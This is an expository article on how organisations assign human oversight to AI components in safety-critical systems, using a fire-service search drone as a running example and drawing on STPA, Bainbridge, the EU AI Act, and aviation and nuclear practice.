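# Human oversight of AI components in autonomous safety-critical systems

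## What human oversight of an AI component means

Human oversight of an AI component is the job of monitoring a machine part whose behaviour comes from a trained model and intervening before its errors injure someone. Such components now help to steer driverless vehicles, search for missing people from the air, sort emergency calls and run power and water networks. In all of these settings, a wrong output can kill someone and nobody can reliably predict when one will occur, so organisations assign people to oversee the components. Anyone who sets up or evaluates this oversight needs to know whether those people can change what happens.

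A fire service might send a drone over a hillside at night to look for a missing walker. The drone flies its search pattern without a pilot steering it, while a thermal camera films the ground. An object detector, a model trained on many pictures of people, draws a box around any warm shape that resembles a person. The detector is the AI component. It is part of a larger system that also includes the airframe, the batteries, the flight controller, the thermal camera, the radio link, the screen in the command vehicle, and the crew who walk to wherever the screen shows a box. That larger system is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

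The detector's much worse error is to miss the walker, who is lying under a pine. The search leader then crosses the sector off the map and sends everyone elsewhere, and the walker may die. If the detector instead marks a deer as a person, a crew makes an unnecessary walk. The pilot is responsible for the flight, the search leader for the crews, a department head for having bought the drone, and the manufacturer for the model. These responsibilities don't necessarily include overseeing the detector, and probably nobody oversees it if the fire service has never given anyone that job.

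### The definition and its layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight of an AI system in use for a specific task as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks". One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less frequent or less severe.

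Oversight must be "deliberate", so a pilot who happens to glance at the thermal picture is not providing it. Somebody has to assign her the task, train her for it and give her time for it during the shift. "Sufficiently" means that some risk will remain, and the definition does not specify who decides how much.

The framework then separates a task layer from an oversight layer. For the drone, the task layer consists of the search, the detector, the crew who act on its boxes, and the rules they follow. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch the search for signs of trouble, the tools that help them (such as an alarm for when the ground is so warm that a body no longer stands out against rock), and their own rules, working hours and lines of communication. Gaube and colleagues describe roles, and one person may fill several. Their running example is a radiologist who both uses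 a diagnostic tool and corrects it. In a small fire service, the same person will often have to use the detector and oversee it.

They distinguish at least three further layers within the oversight layer. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs while there is still time to change them. For example, the overseer looks at a box, recognises a deer and dismisses it, or notices that the drone has skipped a gully and sends it back. Systemic oversight works on data from many flights. An analyst might compare a season's boxes with the places where crews found people and learn that the detector tends to miss anyone wrapped in a foil blanket, which no single flight would have shown. The analyst can then ask the manufacturer to retrain the model, or have the fire service stop relying on it for such searches.

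Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. An officer checks that the flights stayed within their permit and that the supplier delivered the test results it had promised, and can ground the drone if either check fails. Gaube and colleagues describe this layer, too, as real-time monitoring, but in their own example a hospital compliance officer reads patient reports and then orders a model retrained, which is too slow to count as real time.

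The layers also need channels between them. An overseer on the hillside who keeps dismissing the same false box cannot retrain the AI component herself, so her report has to reach someone who can.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. It counts as oversight a person supervising a system with the ability to influence its operation or effects, but excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the same person does them. The wider definition seems more useful for a fire service, because the narrower one would leave no one responsible for errors like the foil-blanket one.

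### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system may not act until a person approves, so a box goes to the crews only after the overseer has confirmed it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, so the boxes go straight to the crews' tablets and the overseer withdraws the bad ones. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains these two terms in much the same way in the report of the same seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Human-in-command, a looser term, means that a person decides whether to use the system at all, for which jobs and until when. For the drone, that person is probably the fire chief.

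One drone can fit all three descriptions in the same hour, and an outsider cannot determine from any of them whether the overseer can change the outcome. In the in-the-loop version, which sounds the strictest, the overseer only confirms or rejects the boxes the detector produces. If the detector makes its worst error and misses a walker, there is no box to review, so the overseer cannot correct it. An on-the-loop overseer with the raw thermal video, a minute to look at it and a working recall button may have much more control.

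Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". Their examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace where the system ignores the person's input by default. An override that is available for only a split second can be just as ineffective. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

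Some experimental evidence suggests that this difference matters. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. Both groups had the overseer's role, so the role alone did not give them the same sense of control. These are reports of how people felt, and people can be wrong about what they caused.

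### Four conditions for effective oversight

The overseer's purpose provides a better test of oversight than the labels do. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. The drone's overseer loses causal power when the drone passes behind a ridge and the recall command no longer reaches it.

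*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the relevant signs are available, that the overseer notices them, and that she interprets them correctly. A display that shows only the detector's boxes fails the first requirement, and training the overseer cannot make up for that.

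*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and drugs can undermine it, but Sterz and colleagues also give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The job itself causes this failure, so replacing the person would not fix it. On their view, a split-second reaction such as hitting the stop button can still count as self-controlled if the person meant to do it.

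*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. Conflicting duties undermine such intentions more often than malice, which is rare. A hiring manager who must both find the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking may neglect the second duty for the first. A search leader under pressure to clear sectors quickly faces a similar conflict when the overseer asks for a second pass. People may also let a bad output stand if they must justify every override in a report and doubt that they could.

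Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They support this with conceptual argument rather than experiments. They acknowledge that effectiveness comes in degrees and that they leave open how much a given setting needs, which is the hardest practical question. The conditions are most useful for finding faults, because a single missing condition shows that oversight is ineffective, whereas an arrangement that appears to meet all four may still have a fault nobody has found.

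### Bainbridge's ironies

An organisation can meet all four conditions on the first day and later stop meeting them because the machine works well. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants in which a computer ran normal operation and a human operator was supposed to take over when something went wrong, and she included some examples from the flight deck.

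Designers automate what they know how to automate, which tends to be the routine work. Bainbridge points out that the operator can be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about, including rescuing the plant in an emergency. The operator also loses the practice that the routine work provided. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people retrieve best what they use often. When the operator has to take over, the process is likely to be going wrong already, which calls for more skill than usual.

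An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automated system must act on minimal information. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argues that the operator has "an impossible task" if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no sound basis for judging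 which of those decisions to accept.

Her paper draws on scattered studies and experience of industrial plants, and the controllers she had in mind followed rules that someone had specified. A trained detector has no written rule to check, so the overseer can only compare its output with their own reading of the image. This works for a deer that the overseer can see, but it fails when the model responds to a trace of heat too faint for the eye, which is when the detector is most useful.

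The shift from doing a job to checking it also appeared in a small study of a task that was not safety-critical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with relevant expertise to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

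Bainbridge proposed keeping operators in practice through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, training on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. A fire service whose detector has worked for two years without a serious error is in this position, and is also the least likely to see a need for that spending.

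### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements closely match causal power and epistemic access but cover self-control and intentions much less.

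According to Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in Langer and colleagues, the provider (the developer) determines the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or describes them in the instructions for use. Under Article 26, the deployer (here, the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

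Bauer, a compliance consultant, reads Article 14 as requiring that someone be able to override the system, not merely be present. He points to draft European Commission guidelines on a neighbouring provision, under which a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. He also cautions that an inspector can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error.

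None of these requirements apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules when technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency calls and operating critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, existing systems meant for public authorities, which would include many emergency services, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

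Section B of Annex I lists the laws on motor vehicles, farm vehicles, railways, marine equipment and civil aviation, including drones. Article 2(2), as the Omnibus rewrote it, exempts high-risk AI systems in products covered by those laws from nearly the whole Act, including Article 14. The only provisions that still apply are the rule that classifies these systems, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and a block of final provisions, most of which amend the sector laws.

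This is because these sectors already have their own approval procedures and authorities, which a second set of checks would overlap. The European Union expects requirements corresponding to the Act's to be added to the sector laws "in due course". In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components, which is a weaker obligation than applying them. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, with matching requirements to follow by 2 August 2028. So a dispatch centre that buys a call classifier will find its oversight duties in Article 14, while the fire service with the drone is mainly subject to European or national aviation rules.

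### Fixed limits and unplanned uses

All of these arrangements assume that someone has written down what the component is for. Gaube and colleagues tie oversight to a specific task, and the Omnibus ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose. An overseer knows where the detector fails from tests under particular conditions. Those conditions mark the detector's operating limits, the circumstances and tasks within which it may act, and control depends on those limits not changing.

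Emergencies can fall outside the conditions a system was approved for. Bainbridge observed that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that organisations expect the operator to fill the gaps. Sometimes the operator has a chance to use the system for a new task. Suppose a river floods, and a crew asks for the drone that searches hillsides to look for people on car roofs and in the water. The camera works, the drone is ready to fly, and it might well find someone. But its approval doesn't cover floods, and nobody has tested the detector on people half under cold water, who show much less heat. The overseer has learned when to distrust it only from hillside searches. If the drone flies and detects no one, the crews may pass by a street where people are still waiting. If it doesn't fly, they search in the dark with torches. The officer in charge has a few minutes to decide.

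## Deciding what the AI component may do alone

The officer at the river has only minutes because nobody settled beforehand what the drone may do on its own and what needs a person's consent. An organisation can settle most of this in advance. It lists the losses it wants to prevent, diagrams who controls what, and looks for commands that could cause those losses. It then assigns each decision separately to the machine, a person or both, because a drone that may steady itself in a gust without permission may still need permission to drop something.

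### Finding the dangerous commands

The steps before the assignment come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. According to the handbook, many accidents happen without any component breaking, because the design was flawed or the components interacted in a way nobody had planned for. An analyst who only asks which part might fail will miss those accidents.

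Suppose the fire service wants its search drone to carry a rescue pack with a radio, water and a blanket, and to drop it beside a walker whom the crews cannot reach for an hour. The decision to analyse is whether to release the pack.

The analyst starts with the losses, meaning any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here they are death or injury, a wrecked drone and a failed rescue. From these the analyst derives hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is that the pack falls where a person is standing or lying. Another is that someone who needs the pack goes without it. The analyst leaves "the detector fails" off the list because it is a possible cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the pack must not land within five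 metres of a person". The two hazards conflict, because a drone that avoids the first by never dropping a pack would cause the second.

The analyst next draws a diagram of the control structure, with commands going down the page and feedback going up. The search leader tells the pilot whom to supply, the pilot instructs the flight software, and the software opens a latch. The feedback is the thermal picture, the drone's height and drift, and the crews' positions. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of what it controls, and the analyst can use this to work out what feedback it needs. To keep the pack clear of people, the pilot must know where everyone near the drop point is, and so needs a picture of the whole area as well as the crews' positions. If only the search leader's tablet shows the crews, the pilot can release the pack without knowing who is underneath. Leveson and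 Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can make such flaws obvious. A command arrow means only that someone can send the command, and the recipient may not receive or obey it.

The analyst then takes each command and considers the four ways in which it can be dangerous:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed. The walker is getting colder, the drone is overhead, and the pack stays on board.
- Someone or something gives it in the wrong situation. The software opens the latch while a crew member is below.
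- It comes too early or too late. A pack released from 20 metres up, while the drone is still moving at 5 metres per second, lands about 10 metres past the mark.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long. Opening a latch has no duration, so this does not apply here, but it would if the drone lowered the pack on a winch.

Each entry has to include the circumstances, since releasing the pack is harmless in most places. An entry also stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst may not cross out "opens the latch while a crew member is below" just because the pilot has an abort button, since the pilot may be looking at another screen. This is probably the handbook's most useful rule for designing oversight, because "a person is watching" is the easiest safeguard for organisations to write down.

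Finally, the analyst looks for what might cause each dangerous command. A foil blanket could hide the walker's heat and make the software treat the ground as empty. A correct command could also fail, for example if the pilot aborts the drop but the radio link delivers the abort after the latch has opened. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that the method can find. A flawed assumption here might be that an injured walker stays where the drone first found him.

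The finished analysis lists dangerous commands and their causes, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing between a person and a machine. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI, provides a first test. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the system, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI component behaves. A person or machine that lacks any of these should not make the decision. The flight software should therefore not decide on the drop if it receives no sensor data about the crews, and neither should a pilot whose screen shows only the detector's boxes. Often both the person and the machine meet the requirements, and the organisation then has to compare them.

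### Delegating, taking turns or combining

The management paper *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) compares human and AI-based decisions on five factors: how specifically people can state what the decision-maker is searching for, how well they can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision is needed, and how consistently the process would give the same result if repeated.

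They derive three structures: full delegation to the AI, sequential decisions in which one party's output becomes the other's input, and aggregated decisions in which the organisation combines the two judgements. *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*, a master's thesis by Carpanese, summarises the conditions that favour each one. The table gives that summary with examples from a search.

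| Structure | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Narrow search space, many alternatives, speed and repeatability essential, accuracy more important than an explanation | The drone steers round a cable |
| Sequential, AI first | More alternatives than people could handle alone; the process is slower | The detector picks 20 frames out of 4,000 and the overseer checks them |
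| Sequential, person first | Few alternatives, but a lot of data to process on each | The search leader names three drop points and a model estimates the wind at each |
| Aggregated | Numbers suit the AI, qualitative evidence suits the person | A model estimates survival time from the temperature, and a doctor judges from the walker's last phone call |

The need for a fast decision favors full delegation, because every other structure involves waiting for a person. Full delegation is less suitable when the criteria for the decision are poorly specified. If the search leader cannot say in advance what makes a gully worth a second pass, nobody can train or test a model to choose gullies. The AI component is then best used to supply evidence on options that a person has picked.

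The five factors do not include whether the decision can be undone. That omission is serious for a fire service, though it may matter little to a company that sends marketing emails. When a decision is irreversible and there is time for a person to review it, the AI-first sequence seems right, with the person's approval as the last step before the decision takes effect.

Aggregation also needs a rule for when the two judgements differ, and the choice of rule matters a great deal for safety. Averaging the judgements makes little sense when the options are to drop or not to drop. The fire service could require the software and the pilot to agree before a release, which makes a drop onto someone less likely but a needless refusal more likely. In the search, it would want the opposite rule, where a sighting by either the detector or the overseer is enough to send a crew, because missing the walker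 is much worse than a wasted trip.

A simpler approach, which Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose in *AI and Human Oversight*, ranks uses by risk and asks for more human involvement as the risk rises. They put a human on the loop for low-risk systems and in the loop for medium- and high-risk ones, and they acknowledge that review causes delay in urgent cases. Risk alone cannot settle the assignment, because the time available to act also matters. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) assigns the balancing of electrical load in a smart grid to full automation, provided that built-in safeguards assure its safety. A failure there could black out a region, so a ranking by risk would require a person in the loop, but the control system has to act within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person. The paper reserves mandatory approval for work such as restoring service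 after an outage, where a mistake could also do great harm but operators have time to review the decision.

### The time budget

The time available runs from the moment the system detects something to the last moment at which an action would still help, which comes before the harm itself. A car travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) that detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead would reach it in about 3 seconds at that speed. But if braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 26 metres, which it covers in 2 seconds.

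In those 2 seconds a remote person would have to receive the picture, notice the obstacle, understand it, choose a response and send a command back. Halving the car's speed would give them between 5 and 6 seconds, still too few for someone who may be looking at another vehicle. The car must therefore brake by itself, and the organisation can only influence the outcome beforehand, through the design of the braking system and the speed it allows the car.

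A drone that hovers before dropping its pack may leave a person a minute to intervene. Whether that is enough depends on what the person already knows. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, collect figures on how long people need to understand an unexpected situation. An industrial alarm guideline, EEMUA 191, allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, or 10 minutes each. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River after a bird strike took 2 minutes to decide what to do. They had long experience and an excellent cockpit, and Johnsen and Park regard their time as an exceptional minimum. Radar aids that help ships avoid collisions take 1 to 3 minutes to identify a problem.

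These figures are rough. Six alarms an hour is a limit on workload, not a measure of how fast people understand an alarm. The Hudson landing is a single case, and the radar figure reflects the equipment as much as the people. Still, none of the figures is shorter than the minute available for the drone. A pilot who has watched the descent and only has to check whether anyone is under the drone can probably do so in 20 seconds. If an alarm calls the pilot over from another flight, they must first find out where the drone is and why it is there, and 60 seconds is probably not enough.

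Drones have an advantage over cars because they can often delay a decision. This one can climb, wait and repeat its request for as long as its battery lasts. The designers still have to choose a safe fallback, which is what the drone does if nobody answers. For the drop, the obvious choice is to keep the pack on board. That could harm a walker who is freezing, so the fire service should weigh this risk before choosing it, and a drone that has waited too long should alert someone else.

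### When approval is worth the wait

Having enough time for a review does not make the review worthwhile. A simple rule compares what the review prevents with what the wait costs. Requiring approval pays when

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × harm per error > cost of the delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the software's drops are wrong without review and 0.5% are wrong with it. A wrong drop does 1,000 units of harm, and each minute of delay does 5 units because the walker gets colder. Review then prevents 1.5% × 1,000 = 15 units of harm per drop. A 2-minute review is worthwhile because the delay adds only 10 units, but a 6-minute review adds 30. The break-even point is 3 minutes, including any time the request waits for a busy overseer.

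The result depends a lot on how good the reviewer is. If review only brings the error rate down to 1%, it prevents 10 units of harm, and the 2-minute review breaks even. The error rate with review also has to include good drops that the reviewer wrongly refuses, weighted by the harm those refusals do. Review prevents no harm when the software fails to propose a drop. An organisation that has never measured how well its reviewers perform doesn't know whether review does more good than harm.

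An average error rate can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that a tenth of the drops take place over woodland, where 11% are wrong, and the rest over open ground, where 1% are. The overall rate is still 2%. If review removes three-quarters of the errors in both places, as before, it prevents about 83 units of harm per drop over woodland and 7.5 over open ground. Even the 6-minute review is then worthwhile over woodland, but the 2-minute review is not worthwhile over open ground. The fire service would do better to require approval only over woodland than for every drop.

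To use this calculation, someone has to assign a numerical value to a death, which many organisations will find hard to defend in public. They already choose one implicitly when they decide how long a crew may wait for an approval. The larger weakness is that the rule assumes known error rates. Nobody has these for a task that the AI component has never done, such as searching a flooded street, so the result would look precise without being so.

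### Meaningful human control

The calculation treats a person as a filter with an error rate. A second body of work is about whether the people involved are in control of what the system does, even when none of them is watching. This is called meaningful human control, a term that came into use around 2010 in debates about autonomous weapons and later spread to automated cars.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, so that it behaves differently when those reasons change. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one of the people who design or operate it, and that person must understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

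Neither condition requires a person to approve each action as it happens. A car that brakes for a child without human approval can meet both, if its engineers built it to respond to people in the road and somebody who understands its limits is responsible for deploying it. An overseer who approves 200 drops an hour without looking at them meets neither. Under this definition, approvals alone do not count as control, although the in-the-loop label can suggest that they do. The definition is harder to use as a test, because people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much understanding is enough.

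Johnsen and Park define the term differently, as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents", within the limits of human ability. They argue that this is a better aim than human oversight in the AI Act's sense, because the Act focuses on letting people monitor a system and intervene, whereas control depends on much earlier decisions. These include how tasks are divided between people and machines, how alarms are designed, how much work people have and how much time they get to understand a situation. Control also depends on whether the organisation learns from accidents without settling for "human error" as the cause.

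Their strongest practical point comes from the hierarchy of controls, an established ranking of safety measures. Removing a hazard ranks first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering measures such as alarms and displays, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Training the pilot to check the ground before a drop ranks near the bottom. Before relying on it, the fire service should ask whether the drone could lower the pack slowly on a line, or land it 20 metres away and let the walker crawl to it. Either might remove most of the danger of hitting someone, and the approval step would then matter much less.

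Johnsen and Park make a convincing case for meaningful human control as a target for designers, but their comparison of it with human oversight is weaker. They draw on literature, expert interviews, workshops and accident cases, and do not compare systems built to each standard. They also set their own broad concept against a narrow version of oversight. The definition by Gaube and colleagues, which includes a systemic layer, already covers some of what they find missing. An organisation can use both ideas, asking during design whether people will have meaningful human control and using human oversight as the name for a job that somebody does during a shift.

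### Human override or limits set in advance

This reflects a dispute over whether safety should depend mainly on a person who can step in or on limits that engineers and managers fix before the system starts.

Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that human oversight has limits. People want a human in the loop when the stakes are high, but high-stakes decisions in a crisis are also the most rushed. Santoro considers late intervention too slow, too inconsistent and subject to the same biases and gaps in information that the system was meant to correct. If a dispatch system keeps sending police to minority neighbourhoods, he argues, overriding single recommendations doesn't fix the underlying problem, which requires changing the training data and how the designers defined risk. He also thinks that if the cues people rely on are systematic enough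 to guide them, engineers can and should build them into the model. His opinion article contains no data on how often overrides fail. In a 2022 passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, Ben Green similarly argued that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them, and that such policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms.

A fatal crash in 2016 supports part of this view. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, so a human override existed. As Dobbe recounts, US accident investigators found that the car's design let the driver disengage for long periods, and that its automation was neither designed nor able to identify a crossing lorry. He concludes that engineers must either make such predictable situations detectable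 or restrict the vision system to places where its errors cannot create a hazard. Restricting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic would have avoided this situation without relying on the driver's attention.

The case for keeping a person involved rests on events that no one foresaw. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, but that infrastructure crises bring cascading failures that do not resemble it. Faced with new conditions, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at interpreting an unfamiliar context and recognising that the problem has changed. Santoro's argument about cues does not cover such events, because engineers can only build in cues that somebody has identified, and nobody has yet identified the relevant cues during the first flood. However, Sharma and Pursiainen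 add that stress narrows people's attention and increases misjudgement, and they conclude that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Limits set in advance are right for actions that must happen faster than a person can respond, and for outcomes that the organisation can name beforehand and never wants. They work best when they do not depend on the trained model. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an ISO technical report on non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. On the drone, such a function could be a plain electrical lock that keeps the latch shut whenever the drone is moving or too high, whatever the detector reports.

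Override is appropriate when people have time to understand the situation, have information the model lacks, and can still change the result. Easily reversible decisions can go ahead without approval, with an overseer correcting them afterwards if needed. Irreversible decisions that leave enough time for review need both a fixed limit on what the system may do and a person's approval for actions within that limit. A person should make poorly specified decisions, using the AI component as a source of evidence. Santoro would probably accept some of this, since he still wants managers to monitor results and catch unintended consequences early.

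For the hillside search, the assignment might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Limit fixed in advance | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round a cable | Flight software | Minimum distance from obstacles | Software stops the drone and hovers |
| Send a possible sighting to the crews | Detector; the overseer can withdraw it | None on the number of sightings | The sighting stays on the crews' tablets |
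| Release the rescue pack | Software proposes, pilot approves | Latch stays locked while the drone is moving or too high | The pack stays on board and a second person gets an alert |
| Mark a sector as searched | Search leader, using the drone's coverage map | Minimum share of the ground covered | The sector stays open |

The search leader should keep the decision to close a sector, since closing it ends the search for anyone the detector missed there. The leader should see which ground the camera could not cover as well as the boxes the detector drew.

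Some decisions do not fit in such a table because they are fast, irreversible and poorly specified. A person would respond too late, and nobody can write a limit that separates the good cases from the bad. For example, a drone might have to choose within a second which of two people in fast water gets its only float. The fire service can sometimes change the task, for instance by sending two drones or having the pilot choose before the drone reaches the water. If it cannot, it should keep the AI component out of situations where the decision would arise.

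## How aviation, nuclear power, shipping and driverless transport assign oversight

Once the fire service has decided who approves a drop and who closes a sector, it has to find people who can do those jobs and someone to check that they do. Airlines, nuclear plants, shipping companies and operators of driverless vehicles face the same task, and the older industries have had decades to work on it. We can compare their arrangements by asking five questions: who watches the machine, who may stop it, what training or licence that person needs, who checks them, and what happens when nobody responds.

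### Airliners

The captain of an airliner has final authority over the flight. One pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out anything unusual. Many airlines teach a pilot to take control if the other fails to answer two challenges in a row, because the other pilot may have passed out. An air traffic controller on the ground keeps the aircraft clear of others. Pilots need a licence and a separate qualification for the type of aircraft, and European airlines test them about every six months, usually in a simulator.

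When two airliners are at risk of colliding, each crew must follow its onboard collision-avoidance device, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The devices on the two aircraft exchange signals, then direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. International rules made the device's priority clear only after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

That device follows logic that engineers wrote. For components that learn their behaviour from data, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes levels by how much the person still does, as described in its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 0 the AI component gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts itself under human oversight. At Level 3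 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The search drone's detector would probably be at Level 1 if the overseer confirms every box, and at Level 2 if the boxes go straight to the crews.

EASA's paper accepts that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operation. It also links the amount of evidence needed to the amount of checking. An AI-based tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. This gives companies a reason to claim that their staff check everything, which would have given little assurance in the case of the hurried graders in the study by Faas and colleagues.

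EASA has not finished turning this into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to each area of aviation, but EASA's September 2026 list of recent work doesn't include one. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Anyone seeking approval for a Level 3 system in late 2026 therefore has only draft guidance to work from.

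EASA's research on smaller crews shows how much the second pilot contributes besides flying. The project studied leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and flying the whole trip with a single pilot. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone is as safe as today's flying with two. It listed five concerns: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs. Four of these concern the pilot's physical state, so better flying skills would not fix them.

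The finding dates from June 2025 (AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025). Earlier that year, EASA had moved its target for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). EASA put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person, without finding that a lone pilot is more dangerous. A fire service could do the same. A lone overseer on a night search also gets tired and needs the toilet, and no colleague is beside her to notice if she stops responding.

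### Nuclear plants

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may operate a reactor's controls, and one of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. To get a license, candidates take a written examination and an operating test for their particular plant, partly on a simulator. Once licensed, they take an operating test every year. The NRC also stations inspectors at each plant.

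Operators can shut a nuclear reactor down, but its safety does not depend on their doing so in time. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, a protection system inserts the control rods automatically. German designers have long had to assume that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems must handle it alone for that long. People overseeing a drone or a car have much less time to act.

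The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that qualified operators with full authority can still make things worse. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light went out when the system commanded the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply. A supervisor who arrived for the next shift suspected the valve, and the crew closed a backup valve more than two hours after the accident began. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first crew had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

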